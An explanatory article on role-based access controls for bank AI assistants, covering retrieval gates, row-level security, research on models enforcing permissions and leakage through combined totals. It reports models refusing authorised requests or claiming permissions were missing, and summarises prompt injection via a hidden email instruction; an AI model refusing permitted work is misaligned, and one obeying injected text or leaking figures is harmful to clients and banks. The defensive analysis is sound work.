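# Role-based access controls for AI assistants in banks, and leakage through sequences of questions

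## How a bank's staff assistant answers a question

Banks hold information that most of their employees are not allowed to see, such as what a particular customer owes or which company is about to receive a takeover bid. They usually restrict it with role-based access control (RBAC), in which people receive permissions only through their roles. A role is a job function, such as trader or relationship manager. A trader who moves to another department loses the trader's permissions and gets those of the new job.

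In the past few years, large banks have given their staff AI assistants. These assistants are language models (programs that generate text in response to text) connected to the bank's internal documents and databases. An employee types a question in ordinary words and gets a written answer without needing to know which file or system holds the information.

The assistant has to apply the same role-based limits as every other system in the bank. Software usually checks each request separately and supplies an item only if the person's role permits it. But people rarely ask only one question, and several permitted answers can together reveal a restricted fact, meaning something the person's role does not entitle them to learn, whether or not any one document states it.

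### What banks have deployed

At Citi, more than 80% of the 180,000 employees with access to the bank's AI tools use them regularly, according to Citi's *Introducing AI Agents* (2026). Standard Bank in South Africa has over 39,000 active users of generative AI, or 72% of its workforce, according to ITWeb's *Standard Bank transitions to AI-enabled organisation* (2026).

JPMorgan's LLM Suite, an in-house counterpart to ChatGPT, reached roughly 50,000 of the bank's 240,000 employees at launch (Confino, 2024, *JPMorgan’s new AI chatbot could make the bank operate like the intelligence*). Eight months later it reached 200,000 (Kell, 2026, *How JPMorgan’s CIO is reshaping work at the bank*). The bank's chief operating officer gave no newer count in *Letter to Shareholders* (Piepszak, 2026), but announced another product, an Employee Assistant through which staff can get help and take action across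 the firm.

The number of employees who use an assistant is a poor guide to how much it could leak. More than 90% of Bank of America's 213,000 employees regularly use its internal assistant, Erica for Employees, according to Fortune (2025). But they use it for IT and HR questions, as American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* explains, and an assistant that helps with forgotten passwords has little information about a merger to leak.

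Other tools at the same bank use client data much more directly. Bank of America (2026) reported that more than 18,000 customer service representatives use EricaAssist, which summarises why a client is calling and recommends next steps. The recommendations depend on the employee's role and on the client's relationship with the bank. *Bank of America’s Hari Gopalkrishnan on AI, Innovation, and the Customer Experience*, the transcript of a 2025 interview at SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, describes two more tools. Gopalkrishnan, the bank's technology chief, said that one drafts a briefing before a client meeting from the client's portfolio, holdings and risk profile. His interviewer, who runs a markets business at the bank, said that the other searches the bank's internal research. Citi has comparable products for its wealth advisers, including Client 360 and AskWealth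 CIO, which Citi (2026) announced in April.

Bank of America builds many of these tools on one platform. Erica for Employees, Ask Merrill (for financial advisers) and Ask Private Banking share an architecture, which lets engineers reuse security and guardrails across products (Lazzaro, 2026, *Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy*). A sound role check on such a platform protects every tool that relies on it, but a mistake in the check could affect them all.

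### Four roles at a fictional bank

Northmere Bank is a fictional bank where four employees use an AI assistant. Each has access to a good deal of confidential material, but the bank must keep some information from each of them.

| Role | May see | Must not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship manager | Client records in her own book; only totals for the branch | What a client in a colleague's book owes |
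| Equity trader | Market prices, published research, his own desk's positions | That Northmere is advising on an unannounced takeover |
| Merger adviser | Files on the deals she works on | The top price that another team's client will bid for the same company |
| Financial-crime investigator | Transactions, alerts and reports in his own cases | Which colleague's confidential tip opened a case |

The unannounced takeover is material non-public information (MNPI), which is unpublished information that would matter to an investor's decision. Northmere keeps it from the trader with an information barrier, a set of rules and systems that separate confidential deal information from traders, analysts and others in the same firm. The investigator's files include suspicious activity reports (SARs), a bank's confidential reports to the authorities about possible financial crime. The other three employees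 must not even learn that a SAR on a given client exists.

### The path of one question

When the relationship manager logs in, Northmere's identity system confirms who she is, typically with a password and a second proof such as a code on her phone. It then issues a token, a digitally signed record of her staff number and role. Every request she makes includes this token, and typing "I am an investigator" into the chat box does not change it.

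A bank employee asks the assistant how much her branch has lent to restaurants, and what the credit policy requires before she can offer one of them a larger overdraft. The lending figure is in a database and the policy is a document, so the assistant needs a different method to retrieve each.

The assistant finds the policy through retrieval, the step that fetches documents relevant to a question and passes them to the model. Most of the work happens in advance. Indexing software cuts the bank's documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, and a second, smaller model turns each passage into a vector, a list of at least several hundred numbers. Passages about similar things get similar vectors. The bank stores each vector with a label that marks how sensitive the document is and which roles may see it.

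When the manager's question arrives, the same small model turns it into a vector *q*. The software then scores every stored passage *d* by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, a question at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against an overdraft policy at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.28 against a canteen menu at (0.8, −0.6). The software keeps only the few highest-scoring passages.

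That formula doesn't take permission into account, so a confidential memo about a restaurant chain's looming insolvency might well score highest. A gate is meant to keep the memo out. It is ordinary software outside the model that permits or denies access to each item by fixed rules. Northmere's gate compares the role in the manager's token with the label on each passage and drops any passage she is not allowed to see.

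The lending figure calls for text-to-SQL, which means turning a plain-language question into a database query. (SQL is the standard language for such queries.) The model receives a description of the tables and the names of their columns, and produces something like this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(balance)
FROM loans
WHERE branch = 'Harbour Street'
  AND sector = 'restaurants';
```

The gate lets the query run because relationship managers are allowed to see branch totals. The database adds up every restaurant loan in the branch, including loans in colleagues' books that the manager is not allowed to open, and returns only the total, £12.0 million.

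The software now assembles the prompt, a single text that it sends to the model. The prompt contains the bank's standing instructions (for instance, to answer only from the supplied material), the earlier turns of the conversation, the policy passages, the £12.0 million figure and the question. The software resends the conversation each time because language models do not by themselves retain anything from one call to the next. If the manager starts a new conversation, the prompt does not include the earlier answers unless the bank has added a memory feature, though the manager still remembers them.

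The model then writes a short reply with the total and the policy's conditions. Further checks may run before or after the reply reaches her screen. In the SIFMA interview, Gopalkrishnan described using other language models to score the first model's answer for coherence, consistency and relevance, along with metrics that measure whether the answer goes beyond the bank data it should be based on. People also review samples of the answers, and he gave the example of a batch of a thousand queries. These checks mainly concern accuracy, so an answer could pass all of them and still give the user the last detail needed to work out a restricted fact.

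Finally, the system logs the time, the manager's staff number and role, her question, the passages and query used to produce the reply, and the reply itself. Citi has promised similar records for software agents, saying that every agent on its new Arc platform will be "monitored, auditable and governed". A bank can use the log to review a month of someone's questions. In the simplest design, however, the gate does not use the log, so a person's earlier questions on a subject do not affect how it handles the next one.

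### Direct disclosure and inference

Suppose the Lantern, one of the branch's restaurant customers, is in a colleague's book and owes £2.5 million. If the relationship manager asks for the Lantern's balance and the assistant gives it, that is direct disclosure, meaning that a single answer states the restricted fact. A working gate prevents this.

Suppose instead that she asks only what her role allows. The assistant tells her that the branch has lent £12.0 million to five restaurants, and that the four in her own book owe £9.5 million. She knows from office conversation that the Lantern is the fifth, so she can subtract to find that it owes about £2.5 million. This is inference, which means working out a restricted fact from answers that do not state it. Her questions form a question sequence, which is a series of questions, in one conversation or many, whose answers someone combines.

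In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) divide what an AI system may do into four sets of rights, covering data access, inference, tools and actions. They hold that access control governs only data access. The terms are their own and they apply them to software, but the relationship manager's case has the same gap, since Northmere has a rule about which records she may open but none about what she may conclude.

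### Who asks the questions

The most obvious questioner is an employee, whether curious or dishonest. Employees have years of background knowledge, such as the manager's knowledge of who banks where, and they can spread their questions over weeks. Some will have no bad intent. The manager, for example, might have asked all three questions for good reasons and noticed the subtraction afterwards. Employees can also pool what they learn. CIO Dive reported that Citi had developed shared workspaces for teams of up to 15 people and planned to offer them to 182,000 staff. If members of a workspace hold different roles, an answer that one of them properly obtained may be visible to all the others.

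An outsider with a stolen account can get whatever that account's role allows. Outsiders usually know less about the bank than its staff do, and they have to act before someone notices the theft. An assistant partly makes up for their lack of knowledge by finding the right document or table from a plain description. Once the login succeeds, the gate treats the thief as the owner because both present the same token.

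A software agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, can also ask the questions on an employee's behalf. BNY, a New York bank, has 134 "digital employees" alongside about 48,100 people, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) explains that a digital employee can be a bundle of agents with its own login ID and email address. PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* reports that more than half of BNY's employees are building agents themselves.

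An agent preparing a client review might send hundreds of queries in a few minutes and place all the results in a single prompt. In doing so, it combines information that the relationship manager had to think about to connect, even though nobody is trying to discover anything. Some banks give agents narrower permissions than people for other reasons. Lori Beer, JPMorgan's chief information officer, told Kell that in human resources a person has broader permission to see employee data than an agent does, because agents "don't have the same thinking a human does". Narrower permissions reduce the amount of information an agent can collect, but they don't limit what can be inferred from the information it does collect.

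### How question sequences differ from prompt injection and jailbreaks

Two better-known attacks on language models also lead to leaks, but they work differently. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document. When retrieval later fetches that document, the model may follow the instruction as if the bank had written it. In a jailbreak, the user words a request in a way that makes the model break its rules.

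Both attacks work only if the model misbehaves, and both leave signs that a defender can look for, such as a command hidden in a supplier's invoice or an oddly worded request. A gate outside the model also limits the damage, because even a fully compromised model cannot repeat a file that the gate never passed to it.

Leakage through a sequence of questions involves no misbehaviour. The relationship manager's three questions contain no hidden instructions or tricks of phrasing. The model follows its rules throughout, and the gate applies its own rules correctly to each answer. Hardening the model against manipulation would therefore not have kept the Lantern's debt from her, and the gate had no fault to repair.

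## Where the role check is made and how well it holds

A role check needs a rule about who may see what and a place in the system to apply it. Banks have written such rules for decades, but where to apply them in an AI assistant is a newer question. A bank can check permissions before the model receives any text, leave the check to the model's instructions or training, or inspect the finished answer.

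### What a role permits

RBAC has four parts: users, roles, permissions and sessions. A user is a person or software agent with an account. A permission is the right to perform one operation on one kind of item, such as reading a loan record. A session is a period of logged-in work during which a user switches on some or all of her roles.

The bank keeps two lists. The first, *UA*, pairs users with roles, and the second, *PA*, pairs permissions with roles. A session *s* belongs to one user, and its active roles must be roles that *UA* gives her. Her permissions during the session are then

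$$\text{perms}(s)=\{\,p : (p,r)\in PA \text{ for some } r\in \text{active}(s)\,\}$$

No entry links a person directly to a permission. Sessions let someone with two jobs use one role without activating the other. If Northmere's merger adviser covers for an absent relationship manager, she can log in with only the relationship manager's role active, so the assistant cannot draw on her deal files. Many versions of RBAC also let senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones, and let a bank forbid one person from holding two conflicting roles.

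The older alternative is an access list, which records who may open each item. If 400 relationship managers need 50 policy documents, access lists of individual names require 20,000 entries. RBAC requires 400 entries to assign the managers their role and 50 to give that role access to the documents. Banks often combine the two by using access lists that name roles or groups.

Attribute-based access control uses rules about properties of the person, the item and the circumstances. One rule might let UK staff open UK client files from a bank laptop during working hours. Such rules can express more than roles can, but finding out who can open a given file is harder, because someone has to evaluate the rule for every employee.

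At Northmere, the permissions look like this:

| Item | Relationship manager | Equity trader | Merger adviser | Financial-crime investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Branch lending totals | Own branch | No | No | No |
| Client records | Own clients | No | No | Clients in own cases |
| Trading positions | No | Own desk | No | No |
| Merger files | No | No | Own deals | No |
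| SARs | No | No | No | Own cases |

A role alone settles only the cells that say yes or no. Each "own" depends on a relationship between the employee and a client, desk, deal or case. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, point out that under ordinary RBAC any doctor could open any patient's chart. Their remedy is to require a permitted role and, for sensitive records, an assignment to the person whom the record concerns. For Northmere's client records, the rule for a user *u* and a document *d* would be

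$$\text{permit}(u,d)\iff \text{role}(u)\in\text{allowed}(d)\ \text{ and }\ \text{client}(d)\in\text{assigned}(u)$$

The relationship manager meets the role condition for the Lantern's loan record but fails the assignment condition, because the Lantern is in a colleague's book. Northmere could get the same result with a separate role for each manager's book, but it would then have almost as many roles as managers, and RBAC would save it little work.

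### Checking before the model receives the text

For figures in a database, the database itself can apply the rule. Row-level security attaches a condition to a table, and the database adds that condition to every query. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, Northmere's condition might look like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE loans ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_clients ON loans
  USING (manager_id = current_setting('app.staff_id'));
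```

The assistant's software sets `app.staff_id` from the manager's login token. If the model then writes a query for every loan in the bank, the database returns only the loans in her own book. This limit holds no matter how badly the model writes the query, as long as the model cannot change the setting and its database account is not allowed to bypass the policy.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 studies of defences for systems that combine retrieval with a language model. In one study, row-level security cut leakage between organisations sharing a database from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, a small improvement in absolute terms. The study had clean data about who owned each row, and the survey's other results suggest that this matters a great deal.

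Row-level security restricts totals as well as records. With the policy above, a manager who asks for the branch's restaurant lending gets £9.5 million, the sum for her own four clients, instead of £12.0 million. Northmere wants its managers to have the branch figure, so its database team must provide a separate route that adds up all the rows and returns only the sum. The database then has one rule for records and another for totals, and it applies each without checking what the other lets through.

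For documents, a common design fetches the most relevant passages first and checks permissions afterwards. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which this design exposed restricted text in 86.1% of queries. The rate must depend on how much of the collection was off limits to the test users, so a bank's rate could differ. But any such design retrieves restricted text before checking permissions, so a bug or careless logging can expose it.

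Thornton and colleagues specify a safer order, in which the search returns only the identifiers of candidate documents, the gate allows or blocks each one, and the system then fetches the text of those that pass. They also warn that a ranking computed over restricted documents can reveal information.

Their gate uses six inputs. Three describe the requester: their role, the setting in which the role applies, and the list of people they are assigned to. The other three come from the document's label: the permitted roles, the sensitivity level, and the person the document is about. The question is not an input, so rewording it cannot change the gate's decision.

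To test the gate, the researchers invented a clinic with 24 people and 105 documents. They tried all 2,520 pairings of person and document, and the gate gave the expected decision each time, permitting 259 and denying 2,261. This shows that the program follows its specification. The test does not show whether the specification suits a real clinic, and the researchers assumed that all users acted in good faith. The result is useful mainly for finding the cause of later errors, because if the gate releases the wrong document, that document's label is wrong.

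### Labels written by a model

A large bank has far more documents than its staff could label by hand, so it might ask a language model to label each one once and have the gate enforce those labels. The model would not be involved in individual requests, but its labels would in effect be the access policy.

Thornton and colleagues tried this with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 and its mini and nano versions from OpenAI. They ran Opus 4.8 with and without extended reasoning, for a total of seven configurations. Each received a document's title, type, subject and full text, the available labels, and guidance on which roles normally need what. The gate then applied each configuration's labels to the same 2,520 pairings.

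Every configuration made the policy worse. The gate released 9 to 64 documents that the original policy withheld and refused 26 to 100 that it allowed. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents but reproduced the exact list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. All the wrongful releases came from errors in that list.

The researchers' explanation is that a document's contents show how sensitive it is but not who should receive it. At Northmere, a memo about late payments at the Harbour Street branch clearly contains clients' financial information, but its text does not record the bank's decision to let internal auditors, but not the marketing department, read it. GPT-5.4 was the best of the seven models at judging sensitivity and the worst at reproducing the list of roles.

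The models' decisions also varied between runs. When each configuration labeled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changed. Opus 4.8 made between 34 and 57 wrongful releases per run. Taking a majority vote over five runs barely helped Opus 4.8, and for Sonnet 5 it produced 66 wrongful releases, more than in any single run.

This instability is stronger evidence than the error rates, which depend on reference labels written by a single annotator. Another competent person might have disagreed with some of those labels, so part of the measured error could be reasonable disagreement. But a model that gives different answers to the same request cannot be right every time, whichever label is correct.

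Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft the descriptive parts of a label while an accountable person approves the list of roles, but they have not tested this. People make labelling mistakes too, and a gate enforces labels even when they are wrong. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that some retrieval defences became vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were randomly wrong.

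### When several people will read the answer

Most role checks consider only the person who asks. But an employee may use the assistant to draft an email or edit a shared document, and then other people read the result. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper by a team at Microsoft, argue that the system must check the permissions of everyone involved before it gives any content to the model. If *D(u)* is the set of documents that user *u* may open, the model may use only

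$$D(u_1)\cap D(u_2)\cap\dots\cap D(u_n)$$

Suppose Northmere's merger adviser asks the assistant to draft a reply to the relationship manager. Under this rule, the assistant can use published research, which both of them may read, but not the adviser's deal files. If the adviser will review the draft, the system may ask for her explicit consent to include something from the files. If the assistant sends emails by itself, it must leave that material out. The rule also applies to anyone copied on the email.

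Human review of the draft reply is a weak substitute for this check. Bhatt and colleagues describe how an instruction hidden in an incoming email could make an assistant disguise a confidential figure as an innocent detail of the reply, which the person sending it would approve without noticing. If the system never fetches figures the recipient has no right to, the assistant cannot leak them this way.

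The rule becomes more restrictive as groups grow. Citi's shared workspaces hold up to 15 people, who may have few confidential documents in common if their jobs differ. The bank would have to accept a less useful assistant in mixed groups or limit the groups to people with similar permissions.

The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on an organisation's own documents. The model may later reproduce or paraphrase those documents, and it cannot reliably restrict each document's contents to the people entitled to see them. Bhatt and colleagues therefore hold that a user should have access to a fine-tuned model only if she is allowed to open every document used to train it.

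Suppose that at Northmere all four roles may read the credit policy, only relationship managers and investigators may read a guide to problem loans, and only the adviser may read a deal file. Nobody could be allowed to use a model trained on all three documents, because nobody may read both the guide and the deal file. Relationship managers and investigators could use a model trained on the policy and the guide. Everyone could use a model trained on the policy alone, but its training would cover little that is specific to anyone's job.

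Finding the best compromise is computationally hard. The task is to find the largest set of documents and set of people or groups in which everyone may open every document. For each distinct access list, Microsoft's shortcut collects all the documents open to everyone on the list, then adds anyone else who may read all of them. Its Copilot Tuning product uses a version of this method.

The Microsoft paper's argument is logical rather than experimental, and it depends on access lists being correct. The paper leaves changes in permissions to future work. Under its rule, an employee who loses access to one training document must also lose access to the model. A bank that moves people between departments every week would have to track these changes for every model it trains.

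### Putting the rules in the model's instructions

The simplest approach is to give the model the documents, tell it who is asking and what the rules are, and rely on it to withhold what that person shouldn't see. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tested this with a fictional company of 45,233 employees and two rules. Employees could see all of their own data, and they could see another employee's data only if they worked in human resources or supervised that employee.

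For each question, the model received the rules, the record of the employee being asked about and five other records. It was supposed to reply with either the requested fact or a fixed refusal. The researchers asked 10,500 questions about salaries, ages, marital status and similar details, and a program graded almost all the answers.

The best model, Grok-2, handled 80.5% of requests correctly overall, but only 65.5% when the user was not entitled to the answer, compared with 95.5% when the user was. GPT-4o was correct on 57.6% of unauthorised requests. Llama 3.3 70B was correct on 97.5% of authorised requests but only 24.1% of unauthorised ones, because it mostly gave the facts to anyone who asked. The other four models, GPT-4o mini, Phi-4, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, were correct on at most 35% of unauthorised requests. GPT-4o mini's failures were mostly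 garbled or invented answers, while the other three mostly leaked restricted facts.

All seven models are now old, and current ones would probably do better on two simple rules. A bank's rules are much longer, though, and *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025), a study of database queries, suggests that length matters. The study used two public collections of databases and gave each database four roles. The most senior role could read everything, and the other three could read only some tables, only some columns, or very little of either. A model had to turn a question into a query if the role allowed it, and refuse otherwise.

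The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model received the policy, decided whether to allow the question, and wrote the query. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. In the third, they trained a model on examples of permitted and forbidden questions. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but trained only Llama and Mistral.

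Separating the writing from the checking helped. On the simpler collection, it raised GPT-4o-mini's refusal score from 0.80 to 0.88. This score combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of necessary refusals that the system made, and 1 is perfect. On the harder collection, the researchers also grouped the policies by length, from an average of about 2,700 characters to about 22,700, and measured how often each design permitted a query that it should have refused:

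| Design | Short policies | Medium policies | Long policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model decides and writes the query (GPT-4o-mini) | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| One model writes, another checks (both GPT-4o-mini) | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Trained model (Mistral 7B) | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The study reports that the two-step design permitted 33% of the queries it should have refused under long policies, which is hard to reconcile with its report that the design caught 97.4% of them. Refusal scores also fell as policies got longer in all three designs, so the trend is more reliable than the individual figures.

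In this study and in Access Denied Inc, ordinary software determined which requests each role permitted, so that the researchers could mark the models' answers. A bank with equally precise rules can use the same software, rather than the model, to control access. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that standard database controls could handle their tabular data. They chose it as an easy case because they expected that models that fail there are likely to fail on messier documents.

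### Newer models and the problem of refusing too much

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models in April and May 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7, MiMo v2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus. It tests actions, such as emailing a file, more than answers to questions. It is set in a fictional consulting firm with confidential HR, finance and client files, so the access boundaries resemble a bank's.

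The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in a pair have the same request, document and target file, and differ in one fact about authorisation. In one pair, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo, which says to send a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should send the list if the memo comes from a verified member of staff, but not if it comes from an outsider whose identity the system could not confirm. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

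Without any information about authorisation, the models passed 5.8% of pairs. The two halves of a pair then look identical to the model, so it can pass only by chance, when it responds differently to the same text. The models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs. When the researchers added a label showing who wrote each document and a list of what the session allowed, the pass rate rose to 49%.

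With the extra information, the models declined 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but the share of authorised requests they completed stayed between 61% and 63%. The researchers calculated that if a check outside the model blocked every unauthorised action, the pass rate would be 63%, because blocking wrong actions does not make the model perform the right ones.

An audit of 500 failures on authorised requests found that in 22% the model refused because the material seemed sensitive, giving reasons such as "this is HR data" but citing no rule. In another 12%, it claimed that the user lacked a permission when nothing in the session indicated this. With full information, 15% of the failures on authorised requests occurred because the model reached the test's five-turn limit.

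The models erred in very different ways. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but declined only 32% of unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three others declined at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed between 33% and 61% of authorised ones. A bank that relied on the model to check roles would therefore change its effective policy whenever it changed models. With a gate, changing models could still make the assistant more or less helpful, but would not give anyone access to more files.

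### Training the model to recognise roles

A bank could instead train the policy into the model. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) did this for two fictional organisations with 20 roles each. Each version of their training data had 6,000 examples, about half of which called for a refusal. Some models only classified requests as permitted or forbidden, while others wrote full answers.

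The best classifiers reached about 90% accuracy, but they still granted 19% to 25% of unauthorised requests. They almost always rejected requests from roles that did not exist in the organisation, but did worse with real employees in the wrong role, which is the case that matters most to a bank. ModernBERT Large, the most accurate classifier on one of the two datasets, rejected 81% of these wrong-role requests.

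The study by Klisura and colleagues did not cover changes to roles after training. When a bank reorganises, someone can update a gate by editing a table, while a trained model may need retraining. Training on one set of databases also may not carry over to another. In the study, the trained Mistral model had a refusal score of 0.93 on databases like those in its training, and 0.66 on the harder collection.

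Two designs from 2026 are meant to make the model's behaviour more dependable. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) to write out a permission check before every answer. The model writes the permissions the material requires, then those the user has, then its decision. They report that almost no unauthorised attempts succeeded. On permitted requests, the models were usually slightly less accurate than models with ordinary training, but the Mistral model's accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on one test of general knowledge.

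*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes a language model's internal calculations as it writes. At each step, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers found that adding a permission rule to the prompt shifts those numbers mainly along a few directions. PERMIT learns these directions and shifts the numbers along them according to the user's permissions, without retraining the model.

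Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on questions about medical and administrative records, with four levels of permission for each of four roles. When the rules were only in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B disclosed restricted details in 9.0% of its answers and Qwen2.5 7B in 42.2%. The better version of PERMIT cut these rates to zero and 2.5%. Under a set of prompt-injection attacks, Llama's rate was 1.0% with PERMIT and 14.0% with rules in the prompt. Sun and colleagues offer no guarantee against an attacker who adapts to the defence, and they describe PERMIT as an addition to existing access controls.

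### Checking the finished answer

The last chance to enforce a role comes after the model has written its reply. Banks already use data-loss prevention software, which scans outgoing messages for patterns such as account numbers. The same kind of filter can scan an assistant's answers and catch a card number that earlier checks missed.

A filter of this kind checks only the text of the answer. Bhatt and colleagues object that it cannot determine whether a sentence came from a document the reader is not allowed to open. The same revenue figure might come from a published report or a confidential forecast, and a paraphrase may not match any of the filter's patterns.

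Liu and colleagues tested how well blocking quotations from a document protects the facts in it. Users of their system could ask about certain documents but not obtain quotations from them. An output filter removed short runs of text that matched the source, which reduced the copying of longer passages to zero. An automated questioner then asked three questions, adapting each to the replies so far. The questioner recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system using Qwen3-8B, and 31.7% from one using Qwen2.5-3B.

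In that test the filter stopped copying, as intended. But a bank needs to protect the facts themselves. If Northmere had set a filter to look for the Lantern's £2.5 million balance, it would have found nothing in the relationship manager's conversation, because neither answer contained that figure.

### Documents that mix sensitive and ordinary content

The strongest argument for giving the model some responsibility is that some documents do not fit a single label. Fazlija and colleagues give the example of an HR file that contains both general job descriptions and employees' performance reviews. If the gate withholds the whole file, managers lose the job descriptions, but if it releases the file, they can read reviews of people in other departments. A model that applied the rules correctly could answer from only the parts a manager is allowed to see.

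Sun and colleagues add that access control controls whether text reaches the model, but not how the model uses it. At Northmere, a client's file might include a routine overdraft request and one paragraph about a confidential takeover. The relationship manager needs the overdraft request, and Northmere wants the assistant to answer questions about it without hinting at the takeover.

Much of this problem comes from labelling whole documents. Retrieval already divides documents into passages, so Northmere could label each passage, just as a database can restrict individual columns. The gate would then release the overdraft paragraph and withhold the one about the takeover. Thornton and colleagues, whose labels cover whole documents, expect finer labels to be more precise but to take more work to produce. This is an obstacle because their results show that a model cannot reliably assign labels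 alone.

Where the bank cannot afford finer labels, it must choose between a less useful assistant and a greater risk of leaks. A model allowed to read the whole document on the user's behalf would, on present evidence, sometimes reveal more than it should. That risk is easier to justify for a file of meeting notes than for a SAR. Model-side judgement is also safer behind a gate, because a mistake can then expose only documents that the gate has already released. Fazlija and colleagues accept this order of defence, since they intend model-side judgement to "complement, not replace" established controls.

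They also argue that harmless-looking snippets from several retrieved texts can together let the model, or its reader, work out something that none of them states. Finer labels do not solve this problem, because each snippet may already have the right label and the gate may correctly release each one.

### Each request on its own

The gate in Privacy Conductor decides from the six inputs and does not consult "any prior request". An auditor can therefore reproduce any decision from the policy and the labels, and an employee who asks for the same document twice gets the same result unless an input has changed. RBAC sessions do not add a memory of earlier requests, since they record which roles are active but not what the user has learned. Some access rules depend on a person's history, but they need a record that this gate does not use.

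Researchers have mostly tested these defences one request at a time as well. Of the 118 studies in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 51 allowed the attacker a single query, and only 11 let the attacker send several queries and adapt them to earlier replies. Only 16 considered an attacker who, like the relationship manager, was an authorised user of the system.

Even with perfect labels, row-level security and an up-to-date list of every manager's clients, Northmere's gate would approve a manager's request for the branch's total restaurant lending, whether or not she had just asked what her four restaurant clients owe.

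## How totals and counts reveal a single record

The relationship manager worked out the Lantern's debt using four loan records that she was allowed to open. But someone who isn't allowed to open any records can still learn what one of them contains by asking for totals over well-chosen groups.

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models. Denning and Denning (1979), in *Data Security*, distinguished access controls from inference controls, which stop people from deducing confidential facts by combining the answers to a series of statistical questions. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, observed that even the newer access controls of their time kept no history of what information had already been given out, and concluded that access controls were the wrong tool for this problem. An AI assistant makes such questions easier to ask, because text-to-SQL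 lets someone who cannot write a database query get a total for "Leeds clients who are not lawyers".

### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose Northmere's Harbour Street branch has ten private clients, all in a colleague's book, with £84 million on deposit. The relationship manager may not see their balances. She may ask only for totals and counts over groups of two to eight clients. The database contains these records, but she sees only the answers to her questions:

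| Client | City | Profession | Age | Deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leeds | Lawyer | 61 | £12m |
| B | Leeds | Doctor | 44 | £6m |
| C | Leeds | Architect | 57 | £9m |
| D | Leeds | Engineer | 38 | £5m |
| E | Leeds | Retired | 72 | £9m |
| F | York | Lawyer | 47 | £10m |
| G | York | Doctor | 41 | £8m |
| H | Hull | Engineer | 35 | £7m |
| I | Hull | Retired | 68 | £11m |
| J | York | Farmer | 55 | £7m |

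The lower limit is there because a "total" over one client is that client's balance. Without the upper limit, the manager could ask for the total over all ten clients (£84 million) and the total over everyone except the Leeds lawyer (£72 million), then subtract to get the lawyer's balance of £12 million. A group of nine out of ten is therefore as revealing as a group of one. A database with *n* records and a minimum group size of *k* should also refuse groups larger than *n* − *k*. Here *n* is 10 and *k* is 2, so the largest group allowed is eight.

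These limits do not protect the lawyer. The manager asks how many clients are in Leeds and how much they hold in total, and gets five clients and £41 million. She then asks the same about Leeds clients who are not lawyers, and gets four clients and £29 million. By subtracting, she learns that there is one Leeds lawyer, who holds £12 million. If there were two Leeds lawyers, the subtraction would give her only their combined balance.

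This technique is called differencing, and it works on large groups as well as small ones. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of someone asking how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Each count may cover thousands of people, but subtracting the second from the first shows whether Mr X has the trait.

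The two totals can also cover the same group at different times. If five Leeds clients held £41 million last week and six hold £47 million this week, the new client probably brought in about £6 million. Denning and Schlorer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, thought database changes could probably be ignored unless the people asking for statistics could also alter the records. That seems too relaxed for a bank, where colleagues often know which week a wealthy client arrived.

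### Why a larger minimum does not help

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that limits on group size almost always fail. A tracker is a description of a permitted group that lets someone calculate the answer to a forbidden question. "Leeds clients who are not lawyers" is an individual tracker, a type that the researcher Jan Schlörer had described earlier. To build one, the questioner splits what she knows about a person into two parts, *A* (lives in Leeds) and *B* (is a lawyer). If *q* is any total or count, then

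$$q(A \text{ and } B)=q(A)-q(A \text{ and not } B)$$

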